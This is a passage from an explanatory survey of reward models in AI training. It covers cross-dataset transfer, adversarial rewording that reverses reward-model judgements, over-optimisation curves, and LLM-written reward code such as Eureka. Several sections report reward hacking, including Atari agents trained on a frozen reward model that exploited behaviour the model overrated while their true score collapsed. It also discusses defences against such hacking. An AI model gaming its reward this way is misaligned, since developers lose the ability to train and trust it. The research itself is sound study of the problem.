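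These results come from a small backbone, the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B. Verhoeven and colleagues also deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. Ordinary training therefore probably memorises less. When they repeated the PRISM analysis with a three-billion-parameter backbone, the scores correlated strongly with those from the smaller one, and the ranking of features was nearly the same. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues decline to extend their conclusions to models above ten billion parameters, which may well include commercial reward models.

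### Changing the surface and keeping the content

A reward model that relies on style may misjudge answers when the style changes. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark with pairs of answers at three levels of difficulty. In the hard pairs, surface cues are misleading. A standard reward model with a four-billion-parameter backbone (Qwen3-4B) chose correctly in 91.3% of easy pairs and 41.3% of hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, so its scores must often have followed cues that pointed to the worse answer. Doubling the backbone to eight billion parameters raised the hard score to 49.8%. A public reward model with 27 billion parameters and different training data scored 54.9% on the hard pairs.

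The DynaCF method reduces the influence of pairs from which the model seems to learn shortcuts. Before training, simple rules produce plainer versions of each winning response, for instance by removing headings, repetition and confident phrases. During training, the current model scores both the original and the plainer versions. If the plainer style changes the score gap a lot, or makes the losing response score higher, the pair gets less weight, with a minimum of a tenth. This raised accuracy on hard pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller backbone and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger, with almost no change on easy pairs.

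The improvement still leaves the smaller model at chance on the hard pairs. When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%. Whether a pair teaches the model a shortcut depends on what the model has learned so far, which makes it hard to clean a dataset in advance.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looked for the smallest rewording that would reverse a reward model's judgement. It used 2,312 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and two strong public reward models from the Skywork series, which got 61.9% and 63.8% of the pairs right. For each correct judgement, a program found the words that most influenced the scores and had GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning, for up to 15 rounds. This reversed 41.0% of the first model's correct judgements and 37.8% of the second's. In one pair, a user says that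 getting drunk makes them feel better. The better reply suggests breathing exercises, and the worse one expresses pleasure that the user enjoys drinking. After both were lightly reworded, the reward model scored the worse reply higher.

These are worst-case rates, because the program kept searching until it succeeded or ran out of rounds. Random paraphrases would reverse far fewer judgements. The worst case still matters if a policy is trained against the reward, since that training also searches for high scores.

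### Transfer from one preference dataset to another

The experiments so far show why a reward model might fail on new data, but they don't measure how much accuracy it loses. Le and colleagues trained reward models on one dataset and tested those same models, without any new labels, on others meant to capture the same quality. For helpfulness, they used HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback. They found the following accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B as the backbone and the datasets' own (gold) labels.

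| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

*Percentage of preference pairs judged correctly; guessing would give 50.*

The HelpSteer3 model drops from 79.3% on its own test set to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Part of this 18-point fall occurs because Anthropic Helpful is harder for any model to predict. Even a model trained on it reaches only 72.6%, and compared fairly, against that model, the HelpSteer3 model loses about 12 points. It keeps roughly half of the attainable advantage over guessing on Anthropic Helpful and six sevenths of it on UltraFeedback. Every model in the table stays above chance on all the test sets.

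Across both model families in the experiment, Llama and Qwen, training on a different dataset from the one used for testing lowered scores by an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. Labels from the target dataset aren't always the best ones to train on. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the three harmlessness datasets, the Llama model trained on that dataset scored 89.3%, compared with 92.6% for the one trained on Anthropic Harmless and 96.5% for the one trained on RAIL. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. RAIL is less than a third of the size of PKU-SafeRLHF, so the amount of training data can't explain its better result.

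#### Weak labels and the loss they add

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in a second difficulty, that labels will be poor if AI systems produce work people can't judge well. Researchers imitate this by having a small model supervise a larger one, a setup known as weak-to-strong generalisation. In this study, a one-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on gold labels for half of a dataset and then labelled the other half. An eight-billion-parameter model learned only from the smaller model's labels.

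When the large model learned from weak HelpSteer3 labels, it scored 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful's gold labels scored 72.64%, and one trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels 60.98%. The total gap therefore splits into two parts:

72.64 − 54.42 = (72.64 − 60.98) + (60.98 − 54.42) = 11.66 + 6.56

The change of dataset accounts for 11.66 points of the loss and the weak labels for 6.56, which makes this one of the worse cases. Averaged over all 24 transfers, the change of dataset accounted for 5.22 points and weak labels for another 1.15. Better labels on the original data would therefore have recovered less than a fifth of the average loss.

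The damage from weak labels is also easy to miss. When trained on weak labels for UltraFeedback, the large Llama model scored 76.7% on the UltraFeedback test set, close to the 77.3% it reached with gold labels. On Anthropic Helpful, it scored 62.7%, barely above its small teacher's 62.1%. A developer who saw only the UltraFeedback result would think the large model had improved on its teacher in general.

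#### Anchoring to the backbone

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset overwrites general knowledge in the backbone that would have helped elsewhere. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the backbone during training and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

L = L_preference + λ · mean (h − h_frozen)²

The values h are the activations of the network's last layer for each piece of the response, h_frozen are those of the frozen copy, and λ is 0.0001. The network can still learn from the preference labels, but large changes to its representations are penalized. Training takes about 14% longer, and the developer discards the frozen copy afterwards.

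In the transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, anchoring raised the Llama model's accuracy from 54.42% to 61.15%, slightly above the 60.98% from gold HelpSteer3 labels. Anchoring therefore recovered all of the loss from weak labels but almost none of the loss from the change of dataset. On average, it reduced the loss from weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, while the 5.22-point loss from the change of dataset remained.

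Le and colleagues also tested the idea behind the method by freezing the trained networks and fitting a linear classifier to their representations, using gold HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the classifier was right 60.0% of the time with the anchored network and 55.1% with the ordinary one, so anchoring had preserved information relevant to preferences. But stronger anchoring (λ = 0.01) lowered accuracy, even though it kept the representations closer to those of the frozen backbone.

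Anchoring sometimes lowered accuracy. With the Qwen models, going from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, it scored 56.8%, while ordinary training and the small teacher both scored 59.4%. Changing λ or the anchored layer did not fix this. Gold labels gave only 58.4%, which suggests that training on HelpSteer3 does not teach this backbone what Anthropic's judges wanted. With Llama, going from Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3, anchoring lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 66.3%.

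#### What changes when the dataset changes

The 5.22 points are hard to interpret because the datasets differ in several ways at once. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens (words or parts of words) and winning responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. The labels were also collected differently. Anthropic's judges picked one of two answers, several annotators graded how much better one HelpSteer3 answer was than the other, and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's answers on several qualities.

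Some of the loss may therefore be disagreement about what "helpful" means. If Anthropic's judges preferred brief answers where HelpSteer3's annotators wanted thorough ones, even a reward model that had learned HelpSteer3's standard perfectly would lose points. More varied prompts wouldn't fix this. The reward model would need to know which standard applies, and current models are poor at using such information. *RMGAP* tested 24 reward models on prompts that specify different preferences, and the best picked the right response from several candidates only 49.27% of the time.

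The training dataset also mattered in other work, which did not separate the causes. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained reward models on three datasets, including UltraFeedback, and tested each model on all three. The model trained on the matching dataset usually did best. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) argues that, in theory, a reward model generalises well if training produces large score gaps and the training comparisons cover the kinds of comparison in the test. Of the datasets tested on UltraFeedback's pairs, SHP had the best coverage, but UltraFeedback itself gave higher accuracy because its score gaps were much larger. Developers can calculate coverage before relying on a reward model in a new domain, but they need a sample of comparisons from that domain.

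### Explicit and implicit reward models

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs directly, making winning responses more probable and losing ones less so. The result still contains a reward, which one can calculate as

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y for prompt x, π_ref is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. In theory, this implicit reward can match that of an explicit reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* tested whether it does so in practice, with three backbones of two to seven billion parameters and three training datasets. Each model faced its own held-out test set and five other datasets. Averaging the nine combinations of backbone and training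 set gives these figures:

| Type of reward model | Own dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6 | 66.3 |
| Implicit (DPO) | 76.7 | 63.5 |

*Average percentage of preference pairs judged correctly.*

Explicit and implicit rewards performed about equally well on familiar data. On other datasets, the implicit reward was about 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate in the worst case, and the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. The gap also appeared when the researchers changed only the prompts or only the responses. Accuracy fell by ten points or more for both types when the dataset changed, although part of that fall may reflect harder test sets. The choice of dataset therefore seems to matter more than the choice between explicit and implicit rewards.

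The formula suggests one reason for the gap. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the implicit reward adds up a contribution from every word. Two answers with the same meaning but different wording can easily get different rewards. An explicit reward model processes the whole response before producing a score, so it can more easily ignore wording, though it may not.

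With the two-billion-parameter Gemma backbone and training data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, however, the implicit reward scored about one point higher than the explicit model on two of the five unfamiliar datasets. It also scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with the explicit model's 56.3%. With the other two training sets, the explicit model led on RewardBench by six to seven points.

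The difference also appeared in the language models trained with these rewards. In each of two rounds, the researchers had a two-billion-parameter model write new responses, ranked them with one of the reward models and trained the language model on the ranking. On a test of instruction following, the judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 13.9% of the time with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) later confirmed the gap in its own experiments and traced it to how the two types of reward model compute their scores.

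### Transfer between very different tasks

All these datasets consist of fairly similar conversations. In 2023, Clymer and colleagues tested much larger differences between training and test data. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training and another for testing, and used them on reward models made from LLaMA-30B, a large open model of that time. Some shifts were extreme. A reward model trained to judge Python programs correctly judged 84% of answers to questions on American history. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles, reached 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

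Clymer and colleagues designed other shifts to test whether such results reflected a general concept of following instructions or features that usually accompany it. When the prompt offered the responder $100 for disobeying an instruction, the reward model gave higher scores to blatantly disobedient answers. It also preferred correct answers when the instruction explicitly asked for wrong ones, and it favoured common human misconceptions.

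Many of the errors were consistent with a preference for low-perplexity text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so it is low for text that resembles the model's pre-training data. Clymer and colleagues compared their reward models with a crude rule that needs no reward training and always picks the response with lower perplexity. The reward models agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples but were correct on only 66%, so they picked the response that looked more like ordinary internet text more often than the one that followed the instruction.

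This complicates the argument that a pre-trained backbone makes rewards transfer. The backbone supplies concepts that apply to both Python and history, but it also supplies information about what people typically write, and on most data both favor the same answers. Clymer and colleagues considered whether the models had learned to use low perplexity as a shortcut because it predicted the training labels. If so, models should have relied on it more when it predicted their labels better, but the correlation was only 0.2. They suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up features more readily if they are common in the pre-training text, though they call their evidence for this weak.

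Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the shifts designed to expose misgeneralisation. Their mistakes also overlapped more with the perplexity rule's mistakes. The models ranged only from three to 30 billion parameters and are all now old, so the trend may not hold for current models.

The researchers then selected 15 varied shifts on which standard fine-tuning had done badly and tried seven methods on them. The best, Mass Mean Shift, finds a direction in the network's internal representations that separates good responses from bad ones and scores new responses along it. It transferred better than standard fine-tuning, although it was less accurate on familiar data (86% compared with 94%). On six of the 15 shifts, it was still close to random or worse. Because the selection favoured hard cases, these results don't show how often reward models fail in general.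 They do show that a reward model can do well on remote subjects and fail on a familiar one where following instructions and writing plausible text require different responses.

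## Training a policy against a reward outside its data

The accuracies reported so far were measured on fixed collections of answers. During training, a policy keeps generating new answers, and each update makes high-scoring ones more common. If the reward model overrates some rare kind of answer, the policy is quite likely to learn to produce it, even if the reward model scores other answers accurately.

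### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that one in every thousand answers is bad but gets the top score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the model's accuracy on a held-out test of random pairs would be at least 99.8%. But if a policy writes n answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), it returns a bad answer about 1% of the time when n = 10 and 63% of the time when n = 1,000.

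Accuracy therefore depends on where the pairs come from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a chosen distribution D of answer pairs:

acc_D(r) = probability that r and the true reward put a pair drawn from D in the same order

The gap that matters for training is then

gap = acc_held-out(r) − acc_policy(r)

where the first term uses pairs that resemble the reward model's training data and the second uses pairs written by the policy being trained. Benchmarks measure something like the first term, while reinforcement learning depends on the second. Even in a familiar domain, the gap can widen during training as the policy's answers change.

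### A frozen reward model in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports the frozen-reward experiment that Leike and colleagues later reproduced. Agents trained on nine Atari games without access to the game score. The reward model took screen images as input and learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. In most of the experiments, the judge was a program that knew the true score, so human error is unlikely to explain the results. The agent and reward model trained together in a repeated cycle. The agent played for a while, the judge compared clips of its recent play, and the reward model learned from those comparisons before play resumed.

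The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent didn't do significantly better in any game, even though starting with a finished reward model should have made its job easier, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games its predicted reward rose dramatically while its true score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

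The game and the goal were the same, but the new agent had reached situations that nobody had labelled. In the original runs, the judge could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common in the agent's play, and Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. Labelling the new agent's behaviour is an awkward remedy for transfer, because reusing a reward was supposed to avoid the need for new labels.

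Leike and colleagues concluded that a reward model has to be accurate about states the agent has never visited, so that the agent seeks out good ones and avoids bad ones. They had no principled way to achieve this. Instead, they suggested widening the training data, or detecting unfamiliar situations and referring them to a person.

### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a learned reward before its true reward starts to fall. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model while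 tracking the gold score.

They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is 0 for an unchanged policy, and for best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score followed two curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

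Here α determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is d − 0.1d², which peaks at 2.5 when d = α/(2β) = 5. A less reliable reward model might have the same α but β = 0.2, and the true reward would then peak at only 1.25, when d = 2.5.

| Distance d | True reward, β = 0.1 | True reward, β = 0.2 |
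|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 1.88 | −3.75 |

Doubling β halves both the useful distance and the best attainable reward. At d = 5, the policy trained against the less reliable reward model has lost all the reward it gained, though that model's score may still be rising.

Reaching d = 2.5 takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, whereas d = 5 would take about 200 billion, so sampling would not reach the better model's peak in practice. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which falls sharply as β grows. But values of d aren't comparable between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the policy and to over-optimise it.

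They also suggested that ordinary noise in a reward model's scores wastes some of the optimisation and so lowers α. Under simple assumptions about the noise, the true reward would keep rising, but more slowly than predicted. They attributed the eventual decline, and so most of β, to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Developers commonly add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a policy near its starting point, but this did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that point and had the same effect as stopping early.

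The same formula gives the gain from fresh labels. If a developer splits the training into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with a newly trained reward model, and α and β stay the same from round to round, the final true reward is βd log k higher than it would be with a single round. The new labels reduce the loss from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from noise.

All of this happened without a change of domain, because the reward model and the policy received the same kind of prompts. The danger is probably greater than the curves show if the prompts are unfamiliar as well.

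### Later work on the curves

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train a policy without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that a policy can still exploit other shortcuts after a known one is blocked.

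Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve. No policy can then gain more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. The comparisons provide no information about any other response.

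Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts. Since p appears only in the product pM, making comparisons a hundredth as relevant has the same effect as collecting a hundredth as many. With 300,000 comparisons, lowering p from 1 to 0.01 reduces the ceiling from 5.2σ to 4.2σ and the useful KL divergence from 13.3 to 8.7, so a developer should stop optimising sooner in a less familiar domain. This mild estimated loss depends on the assumption that a response is equally good for every prompt it suits, which excludes cases where a new task changes what counts as good.

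To test the prediction, they had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. If the formula holds, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak gold score by only about a quarter. The tests only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so they don't show how a policy trained by reinforcement learning would behave.

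### Defences against reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts

Most proposed defences against reward hacking have been tested only on data similar to the reward model's training data, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025; ICLR 2026). They trained reward models on preference pairs from Skywork80K, then optimised a two-billion-parameter Gemma policy on prompts from Unified-Feedback, using both reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n with n up to 405. A seven-billion-parameter gold model trained on Unified-Feedback measured the true reward.

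When the reward model was also a small Gemma model, two existing defences each failed one of the tests. With ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, the gold score fell during PPO. With GRM, which trains the reward model to keep generating text as well as scoring it, the gold score rose during PPO but fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, SMORM, trains two outputs on a shared backbone:

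L = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)) + ‖m(answer) − ratings‖²

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for a single score s. The second trains m to predict human annotators' separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, taken from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Training on these ratings should help the backbone distinguish several aspects of quality, which makes it harder for a policy to raise its score by exaggerating one feature. With SMORM, the gold score rose in both tests, even when only s supplied the reward. Averaging two separately trained models did worse in best-of-n than an ordinary reward model, so sharing the backbone seems to matter.

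The benefit was less clear-cut with a stronger backbone. When Zhang and colleagues built the reward models from Mistral-7B, neither the ordinary model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM still reached higher gold scores. With 40,000 preference pairs, SMORM also raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2% to 71.0% for Gemma and from 68.5% to 77.8% for Mistral. The paper's claim that a seven-billion-parameter model outperforms one with 70 billion rests on a difference of 0.2 points (89.0 against 88.8).

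Two theorems accompany the method. The first gives a lower bound on the average predicted rating:

average of m ≥ c · s − ε

The constant c is non-negative if the preferences and ratings agree on the whole, so a high s guarantees a fairly high m, provided that ε is small. But m is also a prediction, and an answer that both outputs score too highly can still satisfy the bound. The second theorem shows that joint training reduces the error of both outputs when data are plentiful, because each kind of label adds information about the shared parameters, but it doesn't cover a change of distribution. The evidence for SMORM on unfamiliar prompts therefore comes from the experiments, which used one pair of datasets and a gold model in place of human judges.

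### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

In at least one robotics simulation, a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts correlated with the final performance of the policy trained on it (r = 0.83). *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to watch a robot's attempt and rate its progress from 1 to 5. The study saved versions from different stages of this training, measured each version's average error on held-out attempts, and used each as the reward for reinforcement learning on three simulated manipulation tasks.

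This is good evidence that accuracy matters, but the conditions made a high correlation more likely. The held-out attempts came from the training tasks, and the versions ranged from an untouched general-purpose model to a fully trained one. The type of reward also mattered. Policies trained on learned progress ratings did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, while those trained on a learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse.

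Razin and colleagues show that accuracy does not capture reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores differ across the answers a policy is likely to give. If a policy gives two answers equally often and they score 1 and 0, the variance is 0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same but the variance is 0.0001, so training pushes the policy only very weakly towards the better answer. They prove that the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as variance^(−1/3), which makes the minimum time about 14 times longer in the second case.

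Rescaling the scores would fix that example, and developers usually do rescale them. But rescaling doesn't help if most of the reward model's range separates answers the policy hardly ever gives. For instance, the model might score fluent text far above gibberish but good answers only slightly above mediocre ones. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another very slowly, as Razin and colleagues also prove. Training could be slow when a developer reuses a reward model with a new policy, even if the model's rankings remain correct.

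They also show that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from one that gets nearly every pair of answers wrong. With 100 possible answers, for example, a model that scores the best one far above the rest but misorders all the other pairs is right on only 2% of pairs, yet training on it still pushes the policy towards the best answer. The proof uses simplified policies with a separate parameter for each answer, but in experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters, a learned reward with high variance could still produce a better policy than the true reward. Errors still matter, because a reward model that scores bad answers far above good ones would quickly train the policy to give bad answers.

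Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model's accuracy should predict best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results. The benchmark in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users, and usually tests whether a reward model scores the one correct answer above three incorrect ones. As expected, benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results but were only a helpful signal for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A policy could do much worse if its reward model came from a different lineage of language models than the policy, so choosing the top model on the benchmark wasn't enough. One of the benchmark's six parts also checks the size of the score gaps, by testing whether correct answers differ less in score from one another than from incorrect ones.

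*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with poorer policies after training. This needn't contradict the robot result, since accuracy can explain little among strong models with similar scores. Accuracy seems useful for rejecting bad reward models but much less reliable for choosing among good ones.

### Testing a reward without reinforcement learning

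Training a policy on every candidate reward would test the rewards directly, but it takes a lot of computation, and a good reward can look bad if the training goes wrong. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a measure called PPAC that needs neither reinforcement learning nor the true reward. It starts from pairs of trajectories, the better one from an expert and the worse one from a weaker policy.

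The procedure first imitates the weaker policy and estimates each action's value from the expert's trajectories. It then shifts the imitation towards the expert in small steps, which gives a series of policies, each better than the last if the estimate is exact. Finally, it runs these policies and checks whether the candidate reward ranks them in the same order. A score of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

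Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on rewards whose quality they already knew, in a grid world where an agent must fetch a key and in a simulated running task. TAC, an earlier measure that uses only pairwise preferences, gave the same results as PPAC in both environments.

| Candidate reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, grid world | PPAC, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
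| True reward with potential-based shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC correctly ranked the rewards and treated the shaped reward as equivalent to the true one. But the experiment used five hand-made rewards in two fairly simple environments, and it didn't test whether PPAC predicts how well policies trained on learned rewards perform. The method also needs enough expert trajectories for a reliable estimate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is evidence for a reward only within the range of behaviour those trajectories cover. A loophole like those in the Atari games could lie outside that range and not affect the score.

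## Reward functions written by language models

A reward program applies the same formula to every state, including states nobody foresaw, instead of extrapolating from labelled examples as a reward model does. Whether the formula suits the task depends on the information the language model had about the task and on how someone checked the result.

### How Eureka searches for a reward

Most later systems follow the pattern that Ma, Liang and colleagues set in *EUREKA* (2023). The user supplies a short description of the task, such as "To open the cabinet door", and the source code of the simulated environment. A script trims the code to the part that defines the variables for the robot and its surroundings. GPT-4 receives the description and the trimmed code, along with general advice on writing rewards, and writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some crash, but in every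 environment at least one of the first 16 ran.

Eureka then trains a policy on each working program and scores it with the fitness function. For the cabinet, the fitness function checks whether the door has opened beyond a fixed point. Eureka sends the program with the best-scoring policy back to GPT-4, along with a report that lists the value of each reward component at several points during training, next to the fitness score. Fixed instructions explain how to read the report. For example, if a component hardly changes, the policy isn't learning to influence it, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. GPT-4 writes 16 new programs on this basis. After five rounds, Eureka returns the best program it has found.

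One published example concerns a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. Slightly simplified, the program is:

reward = 0.5 · e^(−30 · rotation error) + 0.3 · e^(−10 · fingertip distance) − 0.2 · spin penalty

The spin penalty should discourage the hand from spinning the object too fast. It is 0 up to a speed of 0.5, and e^(−5 · (speed − 0.5)) above that. The program multiplies the penalty by 0.2 before deducting it, so it deducts almost 0.2 when the speed is just over the limit, but only about 0.001 when the speed reaches 1.5. Above the limit, the deduction shrinks as the object spins faster, which is presumably the opposite of the intention. A mistake like this stays in the program unless it lowers the fitness score or GPT-4 happens to correct it in a later round.

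Each search generated 80 programs in five rounds of 16. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per environment, so each final reward was the best of 400 candidates. Every candidate that ran needed its own training run. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors because the simulator speeds up policy training by up to a thousand times, but nobody could run such a search on a physical robot.

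Revision helped, since two rounds of 16 programs gave better rewards than 32 first attempts. Removing the component-by-component report lowered the average score on one group of nine tasks by 28.6%.

### Results in 2023 and two rival designs

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 types of robot, from balancing a pole on a cart to throwing an object from one robot hand to another. They compared its rewards with those written by the tasks' designers. They reported that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since in the detailed results Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is also 83%. This was still a striking result for GPT-4, now a very old model.

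Eureka also worked in a second simulator whose code looks quite different, with one formatting instruction changed. A humanoid trained with the reward it wrote ran at a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for one trained with the official reward.

Language to Rewards, a slightly earlier system, gives the language model much less freedom. One model fills in a template that describes the desired motion, and a second model translates the description into calls to a fixed set of reward functions. People write the template and the functions once for each robot and can then use them for many tasks. Ma and colleagues built their own version to compare with Eureka. It did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing the pole but much worse on complicated ones. For the running humanoid, one of its programs could specify only the height, speed and direction of the torso, and training on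 it worked no better than training on the fitness function directly.

Text2Reward, also from 2023, lets the language model write free-form code, as Eureka does. It uses human feedback, so it doesn't need a fitness function, but somebody has to watch the behaviour and comment on it for every new task.

### The supervision that remains

Like all reward code, Eureka's programs can only use variables that the environment already defines. In a simulator, a programmer can usually add a missing variable, but on a real robot somebody would have to build a system to measure it.

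Most of the fitness functions that Eureka requires fit on one line, and a measure that short can easily miss the point of a task. In one task, two robot hands should pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the fitness function counts a success whenever the spout comes within a distance of 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water flows. Eureka uses this measure to choose which programs to keep, so it can't do better than the measure.

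The benchmark also came with training settings, such as learning rates, that its designers had tuned for their own rewards. Ma and colleagues used them unchanged and suspect that this made training on Eureka's rewards less smooth, which may well have put Eureka at a disadvantage in the comparison. But the settings also gave Eureka help that it would not have on a new task, for which nobody has tuned any settings.

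The method transfers between tasks, but the programs it produces generally don't. The same prompts and search produced rewards for 29 tasks, with each program made for one task, and a program for opening cabinets is no use for pouring water. In one partial exception, Ma and colleagues taught a simulated hand to spin a pen. They first generated a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, then used the same program to train the hand on the fixed sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The policy learned to spin the pen many times in a row, whereas a policy trained on the sequence from the start couldn't complete one turn. The program carried over because it already took the target orientation as an input, so the new task changed the value of that input but not the definition of success.

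Later work has reduced the computation needed per task. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProgressCounts, a system that uses the language model only to produce a rough measure of progress. For turning a cup with two handles, the measure might include one number for how well the hands grip the handles and another for how far the cup has turned. The system groups states with similar progress and gives the policy a bonus proportional to 1/√n on its nth visit to a group, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of that for the first. The language model no longer has to choose the weights of the reward components, a part of reward design that often goes wrong.

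On 20 two-handed tasks, ProgressCounts reached an average success rate of 59% after training four policies per task, about 4% better than Eureka, which trained 80 per task. A person writes a small library of helper functions once for a whole family of tasks, then one sentence for each task. But a person also has to define success for each task, because Sarukkai and colleagues add the bonus to a reward for completing the task and use the success rate to choose among the four policies.

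### How generated rewards fail

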